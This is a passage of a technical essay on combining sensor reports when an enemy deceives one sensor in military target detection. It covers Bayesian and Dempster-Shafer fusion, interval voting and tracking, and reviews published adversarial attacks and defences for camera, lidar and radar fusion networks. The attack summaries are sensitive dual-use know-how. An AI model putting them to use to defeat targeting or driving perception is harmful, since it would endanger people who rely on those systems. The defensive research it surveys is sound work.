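Bayesian combination weighs each report by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that report if a vehicle is present divided by its probability if the spot is empty. For a detection by an example sensor the ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90. For a report of nothing it is 0.10 / 0.99, or about 9.9 to 1 against a vehicle. If the sensors err independently, the software multiplies the ratios:

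odds after the reports = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃

With 100 vehicles among 10,000 spots, the odds that a given spot holds a vehicle are 1 to 99 before any sensor reports. Each detection multiplies those odds by 90, so two detections multiply them by 8,100 and raise them to about 82 to 1, a probability of 99 percent. If the third sensor then reports nothing, the odds fall to about 8 to 1, or 89 percent, so ordinary disagreement weakens the conclusion without reversing it.

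One deceived sensor can decide the combined result if the software takes the strength of a report from the model's own score instead of from measured error rates. In the formula that turns scores into confidence, a gap of 14 between two scores gives odds of more than a million to 1. Suppose the deceived camera reports that the spot is empty, at a million to 1, while the other two sensors detect a vehicle, at a combined 8,100 to 1. The combined evidence is then 8,100 / 1,000,000, or about 123 to 1 against the vehicle. Even three detections, at a combined 729,000 to 1, would not outweigh the camera's report.

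Engineers can prevent this by capping each source's influence. If no report can count for more than 10 to 1 against a vehicle, the two detections and the camera's report together give odds of 810 to 1 in favour. With vehicles as rare as in the example, the probability of a vehicle is then 89 percent, the same as after an ordinary miss.

This cap doesn't affect the example sensors in normal use, because a sensor that misses one vehicle in ten can never justify more than 9.9 to 1 against. Applying the same cap to detections would be a mistake, because it would cut each of them from 90 to 10. The three reports together would then give only 10 to 1 in favour, too little to overcome starting odds of 1 to 99.

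The right cap depends on how likely deception is. Let ε be the chance that the enemy has fooled the camera into reporting nothing. Even if an undeceived camera would miss this vehicle only once in a million times, the probability of a report of nothing when the vehicle is there is

ε + (1 − ε) × 0.000001 ≈ ε

and the report can therefore count for at most about 1/ε to 1. A 10 percent chance of deception gives a cap of 10 to 1. A 1 percent chance gives 100 to 1, which would leave the two detections ahead by 81 to 1. Nobody knows the true chance in a war, but it is surely far higher than one in a million.

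A cap does harm when the dissenting sensor is right. Suppose a plywood tank with metal plates inside fools both the camera and the radar, but a close thermal image shows the dummy clearly enough to justify odds of a million to 1. The dummy would disappear from the map without the cap, but with it the evidence still favors a real tank by 810 to 1, so the dummy stays. If the enemy has built 40 such dummies, all of them stay on the map.

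The cap does very little harm when errors are accidental, because two independent sensors raise a false alarm together at only about one of the 9,900 empty spots. Almost all of the harm comes when a deception fools two sensors at once. A sensible compromise is to set a higher cap for evidence that is harder to fake, such as a close inspection by a drone crew.

### Belief masses and Zadeh's example

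Before any report arrives, Bayesian combination requires an estimate of how common each kind of object is. Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed, does not need this estimate and lets a sensor leave part of its evidence uncommitted. The Australian Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Discussion of Dempster-Shafer Theory and its Application to Identification Fusion* (2015) examines the theory's use for identifying military targets, where one sensor may reveal only whether a ship is friendly while another reveals its class. The paper also notes that some statisticians still dispute what the theory's numbers mean.

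Each sensor divides a total of 1 among sets of possible answers, and the share that goes to a set is its mass. Suppose an object must be a tank, a truck or a missile launcher, and a thermal camera assigns 0.6 to "tank", 0.3 to "tank or truck" and 0.1 to "any of the three". The 0.3 stands for evidence that fits a tank and a truck equally well, such as a hot engine of a certain size. Two figures then describe each answer:

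- Belief adds up the masses that support only that answer: 0.6 for the tank and 0 for the truck.
- Plausibility adds up all the masses that are compatible with it: 1.0 for the tank, 0.4 for the truck and 0.1 for the launcher.

Dempster's rule combines two sensors by multiplying every mass of one with every mass of the other. Each product goes to the answers that the two sets have in common:

m(X) = 1/(1 − K) × Σ m₁(A) × m₂(B), over all pairs A and B whose overlap is exactly X

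The conflict, K, is the sum of the products whose sets have nothing in common. The rule discards these products and scales up the rest so that the masses again add up to 1.

In 1979 the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh published an example in which this goes badly wrong. It concerns two doctors and three diagnoses, and Dezert, Tchamova and Han, in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*, work it through with masses of 0.9 and 0.1. The same numbers fit two sensors:

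| | Tank | Launcher | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Radar | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

1. The camera's "tank" and the radar's "launcher" contradict each other, which puts 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 into the conflict.
2. The camera's "tank" also contradicts the radar's "truck", and the camera's "truck" contradicts the radar's "launcher". Each pair adds 0.09, so K is 0.99.
3. The sensors agree only on "truck", with a product of 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.
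4. Scaling up gives 0.01 / (1 − 0.99) = 1.

Combining the two reports gives 100 percent certainty of a truck, although each sensor gave the truck only 10 percent. *An introduction to DSmT* (2009) points out that the result stays at 100 percent however small the two sensors' values for the truck are, as long as both are above zero.

The zeros in the table cause this, because each sensor's zero rules out the other's most likely answer. Dubois and Prade (1985) warned in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions* that a zero and a very small value can lead to very different results. If the camera gives the launcher 0.01 instead of 0, the radar gives the tank 0.01 instead of 0, and each sensor's largest mass drops to 0.89, the combined result is 32 percent each for the tank and the launcher and 36 percent for the truck.

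An enemy can therefore rule out the correct answer by making just one sensor assign it zero. Suppose two accurate sensors each assign 0.9 to "tank" and 0.1 to "truck", while a deceived one assigns 0.9 to "launcher", 0.1 to "truck" and 0 to "tank". Dempster's rule again gives a truck with certainty. Adding another hundred accurate sensors would not help, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. Bayesian combination has the same weakness, and a zero is the extreme case of the million-to-one report. The two methods give identical results when all the mass is on single answers and all answers start out equally likely.

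One sensor can also dominate when the contradiction is less stark. In a second example from Dezert and colleagues, one source has no effect on the result. Suppose the possible answers are tank, truck and dummy. The camera assigns 0.7 to "tank" and 0.3 to "tank or truck". The radar assigns 0.8 to "dummy", 0.1 to "tank or truck" and 0.1 to "any". Dempster's rule returns exactly the camera's masses, 0.7 and 0.3. *On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* attributes a "dictatorial power" to the rule. If a dummy had fooled the camera, the radar's correct evidence would not change the result.

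### Replies to Zadeh

The software could check the conflict, K, before it accepts the combined answer. In Zadeh's example K is 0.99, while two sensors that both assign 0.9 to "tank" and 0.1 to "truck" have a K of 0.18. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* objects that there is no theory for deciding in advance how much conflict is too much. Engineers could set a limit from tests, as they do for a detector's threshold. But in the dummy example, K gives no warning if the radar's evidence for a dummy is weak, and K never shows which sensor is wrong.

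Another response is to discount each sensor according to how much the user trusts it. If the user trusts a sensor 90 percent, the software multiplies all its masses by 0.9 and assigns the remaining 0.1 to "any". When two sensors are accurate and one is deceived, discounting changes the result from 100 percent for the truck to 85 percent for the tank, 8 percent for the launcher, 6 percent for the truck and 1 percent for "any". In the example with the dummy, discounting the camera by the same amount raises the dummy's share from 0 to 29 percent.

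According to *Infinite classes of counter-examples*, discounting helps but does not fix the rule when conflict remains high. Discounting works well for the narrower purpose of limiting one deceived sensor, because it prevents any sensor from ruling out an answer completely. It therefore does the same job as the cap on likelihood ratios, and the user has to make the same guess about how likely deception is.

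A further defence is that the fault lies in the inputs. *Peeling algorithm on Zadeh's Example*, a tutorial for a statistics program, credits this defence to a 2005 paper by Haenni. On this view, a doctor who is only 99 percent sure should not assign zero to the other diagnoses. In the reworked version in *Zadeh Example*, the tumour, which both doctors thought unlikely, ends up at about 1 percent and the two favoured diagnoses at just under 50 percent each. *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that Haenni solved a modified example and left the original one open. That is true, but a designer of sensor software can also modify the inputs, and has good reason to.

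Other researchers have changed the rule. Sentz and Ferson (2002), in *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory*, survey many of the alternatives, which differ mainly in what they do with the conflict. Applied to the camera and the radar in Zadeh's example, some of them give:

| Rule | Tank | Launcher | Truck | Remaining mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0 | 0 | 1 | None |
| Smets | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on "none of these" |
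| Yager | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 on "any of these" |
| Dubois and Prade | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.81 on "tank or launcher", 0.18 on the other pairs |
| Averaging | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | None |

Philippe Smets, a Belgian researcher, proposed his version in response to such cases, according to *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009). It allows for the true answer to be missing from the list. This suits deception well, because an object that looks like a tank to a camera and a launcher to a radar may be a decoy that nobody thought to include. A result of "none of these" gives an operator little help in deciding whether to fire, but it is a good reason to look again.

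Averaging the outputs of n sensors limits each sensor's weight to 1/n. With two accurate sensors and one deceived, the tank gets 0.6, the launcher 0.3 and the truck 0.1. But agreement between sensors adds no confidence. Ten sensors that each give the tank 0.9 still average 0.9, so averaging loses much of the benefit of having ten.

Dezert and colleagues tried to settle the question with an electrical circuit in which the currents through three lamps stand for the masses. Connecting both sources gave shares of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, which they take as evidence against Dempster's rule. But a circuit that adds currents will always agree with averaging, so it cannot show whether two reports about the same object should be added like currents.

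### Positions and intervals

Sensors can disagree about where an object is as well as what it is, and a plain average of their position estimates is a poor defence against deception. If three sensors place a truck about 4.5 kilometres along a road and a deceived one places it at 60 kilometres, the average is about 18 kilometres, which matches none of the estimates.

Sentz and Ferson give an example of five sensors that agree only in part. Their reports, read as possible places for a single target, are A; A or B; A or C; C or D; and C or E. If at most one sensor were wrong, the true place would appear in at least four reports, but no place appears in more than three, so at least two sensors are wrong. If exactly two are wrong, the target may be at A or C, which each appear in three reports, and only new information can decide between them.

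The computer scientist Keith Marzullo developed a method in the 1980s that applies this counting to measurements. Each sensor reports an interval wide enough to contain the true value whenever the sensor is working correctly. If there are n sensors and at most f are faulty, the true value lies in at least n − f of the intervals. Suppose four sensors report a truck's position along a road, and the enemy has set up a false transmitter to mislead the radio receiver:

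| Sensor | Interval in kilometres |
|---|---|
| Camera | 4.0 to 4.6 |
| Thermal camera | 4.2 to 5.0 |
| Radar | 4.3 to 4.9 |
| Radio receiver (deceived) | 6.0 to 7.0 |

The software goes through the interval endpoints from lowest to highest, adding one to a count where an interval begins and subtracting one where it ends. The count reaches three at 4.3 and falls to two at 4.6. With n = 4 and f = 1, three intervals have to overlap, so the truck is between 4.3 and 4.6 kilometres. The radio receiver doesn't affect this result, and wouldn't even if it reported 600 kilometres.

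A cleverer enemy would place the false transmitter closer to the truck. If the receiver then reports 4.6 to 5.6, three intervals also overlap between 4.6 and 4.9, and the combined interval grows to 4.3 to 4.9. This is twice as wide as before, but it still contains the truck and is no wider than the radar's own interval.

How much protection the method gives depends on the share of faulty sensors:

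- If fewer than a third are faulty, the combined interval is never wider than that of some correct sensor.
- If at least a third but fewer than half are faulty, it still contains the true value, but a deceived sensor can make it wider than any correct one.
- If half or more are faulty, the width has no limit, and the result may be useless.

One deceived sensor out of three belongs to the middle case. If only the camera, the radar and the receiver are in use and the receiver reports 4.0 to 4.9 kilometres, every point in that range lies in at least two of the three intervals. The range is 900 metres wide, while the camera and radar intervals are each 600 metres wide.

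The guarantee also depends on the intervals being wide enough. If each one contains the true position only 95 percent of the time, an undeceived sensor counts as faulty in one case out of 20. Four undeceived sensors would exceed the limit of one fault about 1.4 percent of the time. If the enemy deceives one of them, a single error among the other three is enough to exceed the limit, which happens about 14 percent of the time. Wider intervals reduce this risk but make the result less precise.

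### Agreement between computers

Marzullo's method assumes that all the reports go to one computer, so a deceived sensor gives everyone the same false report. But when several headquarters exchange reports and must agree on one picture, a computer under enemy control can send different messages to different headquarters. Computer scientists call this the Byzantine generals problem, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease.

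Suppose there are three headquarters, A, B and C, and the enemy controls the computer at C. It sends "tank" to A and "no tank" to B. B then tells A that C reported "no tank", but A cannot tell whether C sent two different messages or B is misquoting C. With a fourth headquarters, D, the three uncompromised ones can tell each other what C sent them and take the majority, so all three reach the same result. If f computers may behave like C's, agreement without digital signatures requires at least 3f + 1 computers, whereas a majority vote among sensors requires 2f + 1.

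Digital signatures remove the ambiguity, because A and B can show each other contradictory messages that both carry C's signature. They do not protect against a deceived sensor. A camera that has mistaken a dummy for a tank still sends a correctly signed report, and the computers may all agree on a tank that does not exist.

### Postponing the decision

Every rule so far gives an answer at once. The multi-hypothesis tracker, which helps with matching reports to objects, can also recover from a deceived sensor's early report. It repeats the following steps each time a report arrives:

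1. For every explanation it is keeping, it finds the objects that could have produced the new report, as in ordinary data association.
2. It splits each explanation into several new ones. In one the report comes from a known object, in another from a new object, and in another it is a false alarm.
3. It multiplies the probability of each new explanation by how well the report fits it.
4. It drops the least probable explanations and merges those that have become nearly identical.
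5. It commits itself to a match only when all the remaining explanations agree on it, or when a time limit runs out.

Suppose a truck reaches a fork in a wood and takes the southern road, while the enemy shows the camera a dummy on the northern one. Before any sensor reports, both roads are equally likely. The camera's report favours the northern road by 9 to 1, and each later report from another sensor favours the southern road by 5 to 1.

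| Report | Odds, north to south | Probability of the southern road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: truck in the north | 9 to 1 | 10 percent |
| Radar: vehicle in the south | 9 to 5 | 36 percent |
| Thermal camera: vehicle in the south | 9 to 25 | 74 percent |
| Radio receiver: signal in the south | 9 to 125 | 93 percent |

Software that settled on one explanation after the camera's report would have put the truck on the northern road. The later reports would then have matched no known object, so the software would have started a new track and the map would have shown two trucks. The tracker recovers because it kept an explanation with a probability of only 10 percent.

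If each report allows three explanations, there are 59,049 combinations after ten reports and about 3.5 billion after twenty, so the tracker has to drop most of them. An enemy can try to get the true explanation dropped early. If the tracker discards everything with a probability below 15 percent, the camera's first report is enough to do this. A report with odds of a million to 1 is enough under almost any threshold. Capping the odds at 10 to 1 would keep the southern road at about 9 percent, but that helps only if the threshold is below 9 percent.

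A deceived sensor can also outweigh the others by sending the same report repeatedly. If the deceived camera reports the truck in the north three times, the tracker may count 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1 for the northern road, more than the 125 to 1 for the southern road from the other three sensors. All three reports come from the same dummy, so the cap has to apply to the combined weight of all a sensor's reports about an object, however many there are. The camera then counts for only 10 to 1, and the southern road leads by 12.5 to 1.

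The user may not have time to wait for more reports. A gun crew that has to fire after the first report will fire at the dummy. If the reports arrive half a minute apart, the tracker needs a minute to rate the correct road as more likely and another half minute to rate it as fairly certain, while the truck keeps moving.

### A test with a boat's sensors

Few published experiments have tested attacks on a system that combines sensors by explicit rules. *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (Walter, Barrett and Tam, 2025), from the University of Plymouth in Britain, describes one. It used recordings from an uncrewed boat's camera, radar and Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity, position and size. A separate model detected vessels in each input.

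Three checks then adjusted each model's confidence. One looked for matching detections by the other models, another tested whether the positions agreed, and a third compared the size in the AIS message with the size of the radar echo. A buoy paired with a fake oil tanker's AIS message would fail the size check. Each check added or subtracted a fixed amount however confident the other models were, which is a form of capped influence. The software kept the total between 0 and 1.

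Walter and colleagues measured the result by mean squared error, the average squared gap between the confidence and the true value, which is 1 for a real vessel and 0 for a false one. They used 300 scenes without an attack, 100 with altered images, and 100 for each number of false AIS or radar contacts.

| Test | Separate models | With the three checks | Best other defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.17 | 0.12 | Not tested |
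| Altered images | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 (image compression) |
| Adversarial patch on the camera image | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.20 (adversarial training) |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 0.51 | 0.00 | Not tested |
| Three false contacts | 0.64 | 0.51 | Not tested |
| Five false contacts | 0.62 | 0.44 | Not tested |

Checking the inputs against each other worked perfectly when the attack reached only one of them. A patch in the camera image had no matching radar echo or AIS message, so its score fell to zero. Adversarial training of the camera's model was far less effective.

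The checks reduced the error by 100 percent for one false contact, but by only 20 percent for three and 29 percent for five. Walter and colleagues write that the defence improves as the number of false contacts grows, but it improved only between three and five. The checks probably helped less with several false contacts because some false AIS messages and false radar echoes were close enough together to confirm each other, though the study did not test this.

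Ordinary JPEG compression worked better against altered images than the three checks did, although its results varied more and it can erase small, distant boats. The system's design may have made the attack easier. The software combined the camera, radar and AIS displays into a single image and passed it to all three models, so one set of altered pixels could fool both the radar model and the AIS model, even though the sensors themselves work on different physical principles.

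The checks nearly tripled the computing time, from about 0.10 to 0.28 seconds, which is still fast enough for a ship. A larger problem for military use is that an enemy vessel has no reason to broadcast its true identity, so a missing AIS message is weak evidence that a contact is false.

The study tested only attacks that created false vessels, not attacks that hid real ones. Requiring other sensors to confirm a detection could make hiding easier. Suppose the camera detects a real boat with a confidence of 0.7, but the enemy has suppressed the boat's radar echo and the boat broadcasts nothing. If the detection fails two checks that each subtract 0.3, its confidence drops to 0.1, and the operator sees a real boat marked as a probable fake.

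## Neural networks that combine raw sensor data

If engineers cap each sensor's influence, they can calculate how far one deceived sensor could shift the result. They cannot do this for learned fusion, because each sensor's weight depends on what the network learned in training, so they have to find that weight by experiment. Most published experiments use recordings from cars that carry cameras together with radar or lidar.

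### Joining the data

A designer can join the sensor data at the start of the network or partway through. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, built both versions from the same object detector. In the version that joins the data at the start, software projects the lidar points onto the camera image and fills the gaps with the nearest measured distance. Each pixel then has five numbers: red, green, blue, the distance to the object, and how far the pixel is from the nearest real lidar point. The network processes all five as it would the three colours of an ordinary photograph.

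In the other version, separate branches first turn the image and the distances into features, which are numbers that represent patterns such as edges or flat surfaces. The network then joins the features and processes them together. Wang and colleagues call this late fusion, but it differs from report-level fusion because neither branch produces its own conclusion. Many newer networks also convert the camera's features into a view from above before joining them with the other sensor's features, because lidar and radar measurements fit easily onto a map.

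Joining the data usually helps because the sensors supply different information. A camera shows colour and texture but gives only indirect clues to distance, which lidar measures directly. On Waymo, a public collection of driving recordings, Wang and colleagues measured a mean average precision of 0.322 for the camera alone, 0.238 for lidar alone, 0.350 for joining midway and 0.361 for joining early. The gain was smaller on KITTI, an older collection, where joining midway raised the camera's score from 0.441 to 0.450.

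### How a network comes to depend on one input

Training reduces the average error over the training scenes. If the camera alone gives the right answer in most of them, little error remains that could teach the network to use the radar. Suppose a simple network calculates a score of 6 × camera + 2 × radar − 4, where 1 stands for clear signs of a vehicle and 0 for none, and converts the score into a confidence:

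| Camera | Radar | Score | Confidence in a vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 98 percent |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 88 percent |
| 0 | 1 | −2 | 12 percent |
| 0 | 0 | −4 | 2 percent |

The network works well when the sensors agree, as they do in most training scenes. It loses only ten percentage points of confidence if the radar fails, but misses the vehicle if the camera fails. The camera's value can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. A pattern that pushes it to −1 would cut the network's confidence to 0.03 percent despite a clear radar echo.

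Real networks that combine cameras with radar behave much like this. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on nuScenes, another public dataset. Strong motion blur, which an attacker can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser with sound, cut the precision of both object detectors by about 25 percent. Removing 70 percent of the radar points cut it by less than 3 percent. A network that estimates distances made errors five times as large under the blur, but hardly any larger when most of its radar data was removed.

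The loss of 25 percent may understate the problem. Zhou and colleagues blurred only the front camera, and both detectors' scores levelled off at about three quarters of their original values, however strong the blur became. If the scores cover all the car's cameras, the front view may have become almost useless while the others still worked.

Part of the cause is that such detectors are commonly designed to let the camera propose objects first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This filters out false radar echoes, but it also discards correct echoes from vehicles the camera missed. An army that buys radar to find vehicles in smoke would lose much of the benefit with such a network.

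### Attacks on fusion networks

The early studies had conflicting results on whether a second sensor protects a network. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the network and let it alter either the image or the lidar points, but not both. Networks that combined the two sensors kept more of their accuracy than networks with one sensor. When the attacker could alter the whole image, networks that joined the sensor data early withstood attacks much better than those that joined it midway, but the difference nearly disappeared in the other attacks.

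*Sensor Adversarial Traits* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2021) showed that changing only the camera image can fool AVOD, a detector that combines camera and lidar data. In 3,000 KITTI scenes, the altered images made AVOD miss 94 percent of the 10,920 vehicles it had previously detected. A separate attack made it report nonexistent vehicles 89 percent of the time. A single patch, computed to work on any car, hid 64 percent of cars, while patches of random noise hid none. All the attacks were digital and left the original lidar data unchanged.

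Park and colleagues then paired the image from one scene with the lidar data from another, in 360,000 combinations. The network still correctly placed 91 percent of the objects in the lidar data. So it depended mainly on lidar, yet an attacker could override the lidar with a specially computed camera image. Engineers therefore can't measure the risk from a deceived sensor by unplugging it or feeding it unrelated data.

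A real object has to deceive both sensors from the same place, which restricts the attacker. Tu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, computed the shape and colours of a single object that would hide any car carrying it on its roof. The object could extend 0.8 metres from its centre horizontally and 0.5 metres vertically. They inserted it into recordings from KITTI and from XENITH, a larger collection from North American cities, and adjusted both the image and the lidar points to match. The following shares of previously detected cars disappeared:

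| Network | Object computed to fool | KITTI | XENITH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar only | Lidar | 31.9 percent | 23.8 percent |
| Camera and lidar | Nothing (random shape and colours) | 5.7 percent | 5.1 percent |
| Camera and lidar | The lidar branch | 8.0 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Camera and lidar | The image branch | 26.1 percent | 42.8 percent |
| Camera and lidar | Both branches | 32.8 percent | 43.2 percent |

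Adding a camera made the network much harder to fool through lidar, but let the attacker fool it more easily through the image instead. On KITTI, the two effects roughly cancelled out. On XENITH, the attack hid nearly twice as many cars from the combined network as from the lidar-only network.

Wang and colleagues found that adding lidar protects a camera, whereas Tu and colleagues found that adding a camera can weaken lidar. These findings can both be true if the camera is the easier sensor to fool. However, a car counted as "disappeared" unless the network's box overlapped its true position by more than 70 percent, so in some cases the network may have reported the car slightly out of place.

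Tu and colleagues never built their object. *Safety in Embodied AI*, a 2026 survey, describes another 2021 attack that used a 3D-printed object and evaded every camera-and-lidar detector its makers tested. The survey also reports that a 2022 attack sent false signals to the lidar and defeated all eight detection programs it was tried on, some of which also used a camera. A 2025 attack disrupts the timing, so the network combines data from different moments.

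The newest attack hides an object from networks that also use earlier measurements. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) simulated how a moving car's camera and lidar would record a traffic cone over successive moments. They computed a separate version of the cone for each network and counted it as hidden if the network's confidence fell from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. Changing only the cone's colours hid it from the DeepInteraction network every time, but from the BEVFusion network only 23 percent of the time. When they also moved parts of the cone's surface by up to 10 centimetres, the rate for BEVFusion rose to 81 percent.

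Cui and colleagues also gave each network the altered cone through one sensor and the normal cone through the other:

| Sensor with the altered cone | BEVFusion's confidence | DeepInteraction's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| Lidar only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Both networks combine cameras with lidar, but BEVFusion is easier to fool through lidar and DeepInteraction through the camera. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a network's list of sensors which one an opponent has to deceive. The buyer has to test each network, and perhaps each new version, since further training can change the weights. All these results come from simulation, and Cui and colleagues still plan to test a real cone.

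### Training defences

Adversarial training has had mixed results with fusion networks. In Park and colleagues' tests, it lowered the success rate of attacks that hide cars from 94 to 63 percent, and of attacks that create false ones from 89 to 51 percent. Training on images with snow, fog and other distortions barely helped, and hiding attacks still succeeded 92 percent of the time. Another method prepares the network for noise in one sensor at a time. Combined with a new way of joining the features, it reduced the success rate to 39 percent for false cars but only to 80 percent for hidden ones. Both adversarial training and this method made the network less accurate on normal data.

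Tu and colleagues did better by training against their rooftop object, which cut the share of hidden cars on XENITH from 43 to 8 percent. Extra layers that smooth the image features reduced it to under 4 percent, while average precision on normal scenes fell only from 84.6 to 84.0 percent. False alarms dropped less, from 11.8 to 7.5 percent of attacks. Many of them came from the step that matches pixels to lidar points. In the image, a pixel on the object can lie next to a lidar point far behind it, so a mismatch of a few pixels can place the object's features many metres away.

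By contrast, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training on one sensor could make things worse. Training against changes to the whole image cut the early version's precision on normal scenes from 0.361 to 0.200. Both versions also became easier to attack through lidar, which the training had not covered. Training against attacks on both sensors avoided some of this harm but added little protection.

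The type of attack used in training probably explains much of the difference. Wang and colleagues got better results when they confined the training attacks to the area of a car, which is closer to what a real attacker can change. Tu and colleagues trained against a small object that was consistent across both sensors' data.

Another approach is to remove inputs at random during training, so that the network has to learn to work without one or two of its sensors. If software blanks each of three sensors independently in a fifth of the training scenes, the network receives all three in only 51 percent of scenes. Wang and colleagues mention a tracking network designed to cope with absent sensors but did not test it.

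Such training should help when a sensor breaks, but a deceived sensor still delivers data, and the training can even make the network easier to deceive. In the simple network above, training might change the score to 5 × camera + 5 × radar − 3. A detection by either sensor alone would then give a confidence of 88 percent. The radar could find a vehicle that the camera missed, but a false vehicle on either sensor would also get 88 percent. A separate input that marks a sensor as switched off would reduce this problem, because the network could then distinguish a missing sensor from one that detects nothing.

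### What COMMIT proves

Adversarial training gives no guarantee against untried attacks. A certificate proves that no change of a stated kind and size can make the network fail, so it covers even untried attacks within those limits. *COMMIT* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents what it describes as the first certificates for networks that combine sensors. It considers a car ahead that turns or moves further away, since both changes can mislead a detector even without any special pattern.

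The method is called randomised smoothing. Software makes many copies of the image and the lidar data, adds random noise to each copy, runs the network on all of them and takes the median result. A small change to the input can shift this median only so far. Suppose the change alters the image by at most Mₓ and the lidar points by at most Mₚ, and the noise has strengths σₓ and σₚ. The median confidence after the change is then at least as high as this percentile of the confidences before it:

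percentile = Φ(−√(Mₓ²/σₓ² + Mₚ²/σₚ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the square root is 0.5, the percentile is 31. So if 69 percent of the noisy copies give a confidence above 0.8, the median stays above 0.8 for any change no larger than Mₓ and Mₚ.

Turning a car by 30 degrees changes the data too much for a single calculation of this kind. Huang and colleagues therefore divided the range from −30 to +30 degrees into 600 steps and tested each with 1,000 noisy copies. The worst step determines the certificate. The proof assumes that the data change smoothly within each step, an assumption they checked by experiment. The sampling limits the certainty to 95 percent.

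They issued two kinds of certificate in 62 simulated scenes. One guarantees that the network detects the car with a confidence of at least 0.8, and the other guarantees that its box around the car overlaps the true position by at least half. FocalsConv joins features inside one network, while CLOCs combines candidate detections from two separate detectors.

| Network | Detection, up to 20° | Box, up to 20° | Detection, up to 30° | Box, up to 30° |
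|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 76 percent | 0 | 76 percent | 0 |
| Lidar only | 0 | 100 percent | 0 | 0 |
| CLOCs | 50 percent | 69 percent | 50 percent | 53 percent |
| FocalsConv | 100 percent | 0 | 100 percent | 0 |

The reported improvement of 53.23 percent under rotation is for CLOCs' boxes at 30 degrees, where CLOCs received a certificate in 33 of the 62 scenes and the single-sensor networks received none. The improvement depends heavily on the chosen angle. At up to 20 degrees, lidar alone received a certificate in all 62 scenes and CLOCs in only 43.

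A missing certificate means only that the method could not rule out failure. When Huang and colleagues searched for the worst rotation up to 30 degrees, the smoothed lidar network still placed the box correctly in 34 scenes, and CLOCs did so in 61. This suggests that CLOCs has a real advantage at large angles. But FocalsConv also combines both sensors and failed in every scene, so how a network combines its data matters as much as the number of sensors.

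The certificates apply to a car that turns, or that moves from 10 to 15 metres away, but not to the paint, nets, decoys or false signals that concern a military user. To certify a network against camouflage, engineers would first have to describe every possible camouflage with a few numbers, as an angle describes a rotation. An enemy could still use camouflage that does not fit that description.

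### From cars to military sensing

The general lessons probably carry over, though the percentages carry over much less well. A network can come to depend on one input whatever sensors it uses, and an attacker can look for that input.

Car sensors work at short range. Tu and colleagues looked for vehicles up to 70 metres ahead, and Cui and colleagues tested their cone at 5 to 10 metres. *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) describes lights that blinded a camera only from half a metre to two metres away. Military sensors often work at several kilometres, where small details computed for an attack blur away. Lidar also becomes less useful at that distance, because beams 0.2 degrees apart strike a surface every 17 centimetres at 50 metres but only every 7 metres at 2 kilometres.

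A car's sensors also share a vehicle and record the same scene at nearly the same time. A drone with a camera and a thermal camera comes close to this, but a drone and a radar satellite do not, so a network that expects matching data cannot sensibly combine their images. Learned fusion therefore suits sensors on one platform better than sensors spread over a battlefield.

Rare targets make testing harder. Roads are full of cars, so false alarms at a modest rate do not outnumber the real detections. With 100 vehicles among 10,000 spots, a network would need a false alarm rate of about 0.03 percent to match the two-of-three vote. A test with no false alarms at 10,000 empty spots would barely be enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate is that low. The attack studies mostly measure how often an attack succeeds, which does not establish the false alarm rate.

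Military data are scarce as well. Tu and colleagues could use 77,818 vehicles from XENITH, while *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection* (2026) introduces a collection of camouflaged vehicles with 3,726 samples in five classes. The collection combines infrared and multispectral images with polarisation images, which record how surfaces reflect light. Two of its classes are metal tanks and plastic tanks, so it could help train a network to tell materials apart, which matters for exposing decoys.

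Older collections vary widely in size. *FDCT* (2025) uses one with 461 pairs of infrared images and another with over 500,000 visible and infrared frames. The larger one shows only ten kinds of vehicle, so it is less varied than a collection of that size could be. One of the test sets in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) has 200 images and three military classes. These collections combine different kinds of camera, and a network for camera and radar would need recordings of the same vehicles by both. With so little data, a network may easily learn a coincidence between two sensors, such as a certain engine temperature that always appears with a certain paint.

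The opponent on the battlefield is also more determined. Most attacks on cars assume that the attacker has a copy of the network, which an army might get from a captured drone. The attack is much weaker without the right copy. When Tu and colleagues computed their object on one collection and used it on the other, it hid only 13 to 14 percent of the cars, compared with 33 to 43 percent on the collection it was made for. They suspect that differences in cameras and image resolution contributed to the drop. An army can make such attacks harder by varying its sensors and networks, but it can't count on the enemy giving up after one failed attempt.

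### Learned and report-level fusion compared

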